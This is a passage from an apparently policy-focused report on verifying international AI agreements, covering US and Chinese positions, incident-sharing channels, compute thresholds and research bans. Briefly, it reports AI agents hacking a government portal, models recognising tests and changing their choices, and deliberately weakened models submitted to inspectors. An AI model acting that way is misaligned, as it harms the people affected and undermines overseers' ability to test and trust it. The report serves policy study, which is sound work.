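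Getting a warrant would also take time, and the inspectors in the earlier example of a suspicious cluster had less than a week to act. An unexplained power reading might not amount to probable cause, and a government whose suspicion came from a spy might not want to show its evidence to a foreign judge. Companies could avoid the delay by consenting in advance. In the chemical case, Congress limited how that consent could be obtained by barring the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right in order to win a federal contract or receive a federal benefit. An AI law could omit that restriction and make consent a condition of a licence to run a large cluster, but the courts would have to decide how far the condition could go.

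Compensation could cost far more for AI than it has for chemicals. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). American courts do not treat every costly regulation as a taking of property, so a general cap on training might cost the Treasury nothing. An order to close one company's building would be more likely to lead to a successful claim, especially if the alarm that prompted it proved false. Negotiators could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on a fund to pay for mistakes.

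A president might try to avoid the Senate by calling the deal an executive agreement, which doesn't need a two-thirds vote. In 1997 the U.S. Senate declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments only as treaties. A cap on civilian AI training is not obviously a limit on armaments. Exempting military data centres would strengthen the president's case, but it would also open a loophole large enough to make the agreement useless.

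### What does the American government reject?

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, spoke for the United States at a Security Council debate on AI. He said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN counterproductive and insisted that AI governance respect national sovereignty. It also described compliance with existing arms control agreements as essential to international security. At that point, the objection was to an international body with authority over AI, and it might not have applied to an agreement between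 two governments to inspect each other.

Kratsios gave the fullest defence of the policy in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also argued that international efforts were either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination, and that centralising control in the name of safety made it more likely that someone would use AI for tyranny. Anyone who proposes a worldwide off-switch should answer this last argument, because a body that could stop computing anywhere would hold a great deal of power. The argument is less persuasive against a treaty that only lets inspectors look and report.

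In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working more closely with other countries on some technological threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

President Trump has used broader language. He rejected international oversight at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, after calling the existential threat from AI a "hoax" on social media (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). In November, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle" AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). Read literally, that covers a two-country agreement as well as a UN agency. But in the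 same speech he said AI's "bad elements" need to be managed very carefully, which leaves some room for narrower deals.

### China's support for the UN

China is more open to international oversight, provided it happens within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In the Security Council debate of September 2025, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, urged countries to agree on global AI governance. A year later its ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026) reports. The preference makes sense because China has a veto in the Security Council but would have no say in a group of American allies.

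China's support for the UN does not mean it would accept binding controls. Roytburg reports that before the 2026 General Assembly, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, and that neither China nor the United States joined them. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 stresses respect for national sovereignty and for each country's laws. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026), but a government can endorse that principle without admitting inspectors.

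Russia was more explicit. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that international dialogue should proceed by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). A consensus rule would prevent any state from being outvoted.

Some Chinese suspicion concerns who writes the tests. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy that protect certain firms and make export controls look respectable. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that Chinese observers cannot separate an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Dong proposes that the two countries jointly design verification that runs continuously and uses records outsiders can check without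 seeing a model's weights. This is an academic's view and not official policy, but it fits China's objection to exclusive "small circles" of countries, and the proposal would give China a reason to help build the verification system.

Some treaty proposals also assume that each country will have an AI regulator independent of its politicians. In China, regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials often benefit when the companies they oversee succeed. During an air-pollution campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. An American regulator would not be fully independent either if the president could overrule it, as he can for chemical inspections. Yet foreign inspectors have worked with China's nuclear authorities, which are not independent of the Party.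 An AI treaty may therefore depend less on a regulator's independence than on whether its staff are competent and foreigners can check the results themselves.

### States without frontier AI

Most countries have no frontier developer to inspect or shut down. Many of their governments worry more about depending on foreign systems under rules they did not write. At the Security Council in September 2025, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's population but only 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power".

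International control could increase such governments' influence. They would give up little computing of their own and might gain a say over companies that they cannot regulate alone. But a treaty could also make the present hierarchy permanent, because a cap on new training would let the leading countries keep their existing models while forbidding everyone else to catch up. Other countries would at first take orders from the United States and China under Scher and colleagues' draft, even though the race between those two had created the problem.

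India's statement to the same debate asked for governance that addresses AI's risks and makes its benefits accessible to all (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). A treaty could offer states that accept the cap access to the most capable permitted models, but it would need to guarantee that the supplier could not withdraw access during an unrelated dispute.

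The hierarchy also exists without a treaty. Kratsios told an audience in New Delhi that President Trump had repealed an export rule that placed countries such as India in a "second tier". He instead offered them "AI sovereignty", by which he meant owning data centres built by American companies and adapting American models to local needs. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes this offer as part of a strategy to secure continued American technological dominance.

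The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how suddenly foreign customers can lose access to an American model. A country running an open-weight model on its own hardware would be less exposed, though it would still need foreign chips to expand. French President Macron wants every region to have its own computing power, models and ability to audit the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That would make countries less dependent, but there would be more sites to inspect, and more governments would have to agree to a halt.

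### Would a race cost sovereignty too?

Supporters of a treaty can reply that states will also lose some control over their affairs without one. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. Hürriyet Daily News mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government portal. Australia had not built those agents and had no chance to refuse them. An uninvited foreign system inside a government's computers is a clearer intrusion on sovereignty than an inspector admitted under a treaty the government signed.

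In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by promising in a treaty to do or not do something, because making such promises is a sovereign right. Harack similarly argues that verification gives states more choices by making mutual restraint a real option.

The *Wimbledon* case suggests a limit to this argument. Germany's obligation to let foreign ships through the Kiel Canal came from the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War had imposed on it. A small country that joined an AI treaty only to escape sanctions would have consented in the same formal sense. What a state consents to also matters. A state that accepts a fixed limit on training is plainly exercising its sovereignty, but one that promises to obey whatever a council decides over the next ten years comes closer to giving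 it away.

How persuasive a country finds the reply also depends on its position in the AI race. The reply is most persuasive to states that cannot win, because they would share the dangers without controlling any of the projects. A leading country that expects to win and regards talk of catastrophe as a hoax would see a treaty as giving up freedom for nothing. Much of the argument over sovereignty is a disagreement about how dangerous AI is, which better legal drafting will not settle.

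Treaty drafters can still limit how much sovereignty states give up. At the same Security Council meeting, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would require few new concessions, since most states have already renounced these weapons. For broader limits, a right to withdraw would leave each government with the final say. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If one member of an AI treaty gave notice, the others could do the same immediately, and all of them could resume the restricted work at about the same time. The departing state would then gain little lead, provided that inspectors could confirm it was still complying until its notice ran out.

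## Why is even sharing information about AI dangers difficult?

Sharing information is the least demanding part of a regime for states. A government that warns a rival about a dangerous model does not have to admit inspectors or limit its own research, and it decides what to reveal. Yet the United States and China spent much of 2026 agreeing to talk about AI and to open a channel for incidents, and the wording they agreed on does not define an incident.

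Sharing information about AI dangers is difficult partly because a country that warns a rival immediately suffers embarrassment or loses secrets, while much of the benefit goes to the rival. How much the warning harms the country depends on what it shares.

### What the sender gives away

An incident alert is a warning that something has gone wrong, for instance that a model has escaped its test environment or broken into foreign computers. A country that sends one about its own model reveals to its rival that its safeguards failed, and often how. If the alert is about the rival's system, the sender reveals how closely it can watch the rival's networks.

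Staying silent about an AI accident can be more dangerous than disclosing it, though. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack and have little time to find out the truth. A state whose runaway system is about to cause visible damage abroad therefore has a selfish reason to warn other governments before it does. It has much less reason to report an accident that no outsider has noticed.

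A capability warning is a report that a model can now do something dangerous. Even without details, it helps anyone attempting the same thing, because they learn that it can be done. The thresholds for issuing warnings can be sensitive too, and the US government keeps some of its own secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, security agencies are to test models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* explains that publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations.

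Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that working out how to test for a capability can be close to working out how to build it. Some safety methods (ways of testing, training or containing models) also improve the product. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more useful, so a company may want to keep its version to itself. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and thinks a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

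In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both countries gained from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without exposing weapon secrets. Many AI safety methods are harder to share without exposing details of the system they protect.

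Data on how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are being used for can expose the same secrets as an inspection. The data also goes out of date, so the country has to keep supplying it. And a government that challenges its rival's figures may have to reveal the satellite or informant that made it suspicious.

### Would the receiver believe a warning?

A state can't check most of a rival's warnings without access that the rival refuses to give, and the rival may have reasons to exaggerate. For example, it could describe a promising line of research as too dangerous, hoping others will drop it.

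When American AI executives called for restraint in 2026, the US and Chinese governments each suspected that the warnings were meant to help the other country. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage. The Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering intended to give the United States the advantage.

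Technical notices can meet the same suspicion. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials were meanwhile considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. In those conditions, an official in Washington could easily mistake an accurate Chinese notice for retaliation, and an official in Beijing could do the same with an American one.

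### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the talks being run by generalist diplomats and White House officials rather than by institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

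After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it did not say what the dialogue would cover (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft and the licences of more than 400 beef plants, but does not mention AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the American account. He spoke of talks on "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks.

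The talks took about four months to start. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had taken place, after Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. That same morning, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

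This time both governments published statements, but they used different names for the technology. At the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026". China's State Council published almost the same sentences, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, but wrote "AI" throughout and put the next exchange "in November". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used China's version too. Yet the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

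Neither version defines an incident, requires the countries to report one or provides a way to check a report, and these omissions matter more than the difference in names. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. China's foreign ministry also said that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described the ministry's one-page statement as "light on details".

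Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced on television that the two leaders had agreed on military AI. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

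Those are different rules, because a ship's automatic defences that shot down an incoming missile would break the one about any decision but perhaps not the one about major actions. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so there was no text to settle which rule the presidents meant. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) added that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Whichever rule they meant, nothing in Bessent's account requires either country to warn the other of anything.

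Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Xiao had advised against new restrictions just before a dialogue, because they destroy the minimal trust that technical talks need. Sheehan thinks the United States should also refuse to trade chips for safety measures, because China would carry out those measures half-heartedly. Keeping chip controls separate from safety talks will be difficult, since looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

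### Governments know what companies tell them

Even with a precise duty to report, each government would still have to find out what to report. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand frontier models best often lack the power to act, which is held by people without that expertise.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing frontier models, but its agreements with companies are voluntary and it can't stop a release. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its test results while they put the new executive order into effect. That order encourages but doesn't require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. In the most established secret testing, which is narrower, the Energy Department's nuclear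 security agency and the national laboratories have examined Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024.

China requires models to be registered and tested, which Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from, although the early rules were mainly meant to control information online. It has difficulty getting warnings to the right office. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but can't direct the security, military or industrial agencies. The closest Chinese counterpart to the American testing centre is a network of institutes, several of which test models individually rather than through the network. A message about a dangerous hacking model could reach a Chinese diplomat quickly but take days to reach someone able to judge it.

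Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about dangers they find. Disclosing them can attract lawsuits and help competitors. It might also lead to an order like the one in June that cut off every customer's access to two Anthropic models. Asia Society attributes that order to fears that foreign adversaries could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is meant to help companies police themselves better. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor can establish whether a company has a procedure for reporting accidents and follows it, but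 a government also needs to learn promptly what a new model can do.

Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee comes closer to meeting that need, because from inside the company they might notice a problem that managers had missed or played down. How much a government learns from these evaluators will depend on whether they can report to it directly or must first get the company's permission. A foreign government would hear only what the American government chose to pass on.

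### When competitors compare notes

AI companies could warn each other about dangers, but American antitrust law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products might count as one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

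Which of them is right depends on what the companies want to discuss. Telling competitors about a flaw in software they all use does not restrain trade. But a company that says it has found a dangerous ability and will hold its model back until spring is also disclosing its release plans. If the others then delay their models too, a plaintiff could use this as some evidence of collusion. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

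Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to warnings than to joint limits on pace. A company can report a danger to the government, which can alert the other companies without competitors speaking to each other. This takes longer, and the other companies again depend on what the government knows and chooses to pass on.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government had to decide how to share dangerous information about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026).

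The public learned of the discoveries in stages. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting encryption now in use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if the danger were greatest for government secrets, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Three days later, the companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs.

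They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Withholding the methods makes sense because anyone who had them could attack systems that have not yet switched to safer encryption. The dates could reveal how fast unreleased models are improving and how long the US government had known of the weaknesses before it warned anyone else.

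A rival would worry most about that interval. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it could use a flaw in widespread encryption for either purpose. Warning Beijing fully and early would have given up any chance of exploiting the flaw there, while warning it late would have left it wondering what the Americans had read in the meantime. Allies are easier to tell, and The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies' statement mentions notifying only the American government.

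Still, the public warning was useful to everyone, including China. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, so the companies could recommend switching to those without saying what was wrong with the old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. But the companies also revealed to any laboratory with a capable model that there is a weakness to find and roughly where to look.

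Few capability warnings will be as easy to act on. If a model had found a way to make a pathogen that existing vaccines could not stop, there might have been no ready remedy to recommend, and a warning without one would mostly have helped attackers. It is also doubtful that the discovery would have counted as an "incident" under the September agreement, because no system had malfunctioned or escaped and the companies were testing their models as intended. A channel limited to accidents would miss some of the most important news the two governments could give each other.

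### What can rivals discuss at low risk?

Rivals can cooperate on some subjects while disclosing very little. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical work by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judge that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on research on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations of models.

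Research on verification suits cooperation between rivals because it mostly concerns confirming claims one side has already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing a training run used does not make the resulting model better. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War. The main dangers of cooperating are that engineers might have to reveal how their chips work, or that one side might hide a backdoor in a jointly designed tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults in them.

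Protocols are written procedures and standards. They carry little risk when they record what both sides already know, though countries and companies often try to shape standards to their own advantage. For example, a protocol could include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on how serious an incident must be before a country reports it, what the report contains and who receives it.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster lent for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations can involve state secrets, particularly when they test whether a model could help build biological or nuclear weapons. Asia Society still thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the most manageable early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to gain such capabilities. These exchanges could avoid exposing secrets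 if officials compared the risks they worry about but kept their test questions private.

The September channel therefore lacks a definition of an incident, which is among the safer kinds of information to share. Washington and Beijing could write one without disclosing any flaw, model or chip location, so secrecy can't be the main reason they did not publish one with the agreement. Weak institutions and hesitant leaders are a better explanation. Xiao proposes an even smaller first step, which is to name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also favours exchanging incident reports, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

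Sheehan thinks talks can be useful even without trust or binding promises. Officials who question each other about a particular danger can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about it, even if they can't tell what the other side will do. That might correct the assumption that a rival is ignoring safety altogether. He concedes that such talks may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

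It is much easier for countries to agree on reporting procedures than to send the first report that embarrasses them. At the UN Security Council in September, Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Amodei also wanted a global alert system, but Roytburg reports that Amodei put it last, after narrow agreements and systems for governments to verify each other's commitments. That order helps because a government that can already check some of its rival's claims has less reason to dismiss a warning as a trick.

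## What rule could inspectors check?

Governments have to agree on a rule that inspectors can check before they can verify each other's compliance. Rules about compute are the easiest to check, but the amount of compute that goes into a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Governments care more about what a model can do and what its owner intends to do with it, and inspectors have no reliable way to measure either.

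### Where four proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement. Only four name a compute threshold, and the highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would both set the ban at 10²⁷ and require a licence above 10²⁵.

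| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Time to reach the limit with 10,000 H100s | What the ban would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | Runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days | Probably some of the Claude models of 2026, but not DeepSeek-R1 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 3 years | Only runs larger than any with a public estimate |

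The highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, is close to the size of today's largest known training runs. Our World in Data reports that the research group Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest estimate in its database. The 10²⁷ limit would therefore hold the leaders near their present scale while everyone else caught up. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop companies from training models that large again, although Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current models that are safe.

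*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also propose different limits on computing speed. *A Narrow Path* would allow at most 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so a secret training run would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* would allow up to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which would cut that time to 116 days. A speed limit is easier to check than a limit on total computation, because speed depends on the hardware in the building, whereas checking the total requires a record of what that hardware did over months.

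Scher and colleagues also propose a separate ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would reach in 28 hours. Without this ban, a developer could make an existing model much more capable while staying far below the main limit.

### How a fixed limit ages

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit, possibly faster than the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier would suggest. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If that continues, work that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need

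10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

If work that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today needs six times less compute each year, it will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would keep such work out of reach for about 15 months, and a ban at 10²⁴ for a little over two and a half years. At the threefold rate, the bans would last about 25 months and a little over four years.

The number of chips needed falls just as fast. Today 10,000 H100s would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Two years later, about 280 of them could do equivalent work in the same time, and a cluster that small is much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten add that faster chips will fit the same computing into smaller buildings, and that training methods that tolerate slow connections will let developers spread a run over several sites.

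The parties could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to inspect more universities and small firms. They could also try to slow the improvement by restricting research on algorithms. The sixfold estimate comes from a period when researchers were free to look for better methods, so a limit would go out of date more slowly under a treaty that really restrained them.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

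Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, and that threshold is already partly out of date. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run, even while placing no limit on the pace of its research.

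His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone would miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ as the threshold for regulating large developers. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing was used to train Claude. A government judging a rival's training runs from a distance could make the same mistake. Epoch AI has no training compute figure for about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest.

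*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Plan A, the five-year pause described earlier, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than the plan assumes, more clusters are large enough. But another forum member replied that Anthropic had spoken only of "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing.

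A limit on single runs also leaves out the computing that developers use for experiments and generating training data. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the models it released that year stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Measuring the raw model

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A lower loss means a stronger raw model. Each company would promise not to cross a given limit until it got better at understanding and monitoring its models.

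Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms improve, because loss measures the result of training rather than the resources used. Inspectors could also measure loss before the later stages of training begin.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, at 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

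Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for a low loss. And a limit on pretraining might push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. In his preliminary evidence from four recent Claude models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the model with the weakest raw model to 2.67 for the one with the strongest. However, the model with the lowest score was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

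### Can a test show that a model is safe?

A rule about capabilities addresses the danger more directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that a treaty might require new models to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability, and might also limit computer code to 5% of their training data.

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but failing the test doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the model may succeed with better instructions, a little more training or tools that the testers did not think of. Nobody can yet put an upper bound on what a model can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

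Models also increasingly recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a behavioural test on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This was one test of one model, and it doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result or hid any ability.

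In its own audits, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. It judged that in 43% of the transcripts Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and this had affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An inspector would need to know both before relying on a good result.

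Tests can still help detect violations. If a treaty froze both compute and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained jump in scores would suggest that somebody was cheating. A low score, however, is much weaker evidence of compliance than a high score is of a violation. Inspectors can also test only the models they have access to, so they would miss a secret one. And by the time a model exists to be tested, its owner may already have put it to use.

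An owner might also submit a deliberately weakened model. Kaplan thinks companies would have reason to avoid this, because they would have to sell a worse product or lie in a way that auditors could catch. But a government with a secret military model has no customers to lose. Tests also can't reveal what an owner intends, since a model that finds flaws in software is equally useful for fixing them and for exploiting them.

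### Could inspectors police research?

Better algorithms make any compute limit less effective, so Aaron Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research. Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how anyone could check such a ban but leaves open which research it should cover.

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with hidden data centres and excellent security. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might mix forbidden work with permitted work, although such companies generally obey the law. Academics and others with few resources might continue forbidden research out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress unless they discovered a fundamentally new approach.

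Research is hard to police partly because it can need little equipment. A 2025 study by Peter Barnett found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster to test which of its ideas work at scale.

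The paper lists 28 ways to check or support a ban:

| Aim | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, review of papers before publication |
| Check the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, screening of what models are asked and what they answer |
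| Stop dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Tighter security for algorithms, data and models that can do AI research |

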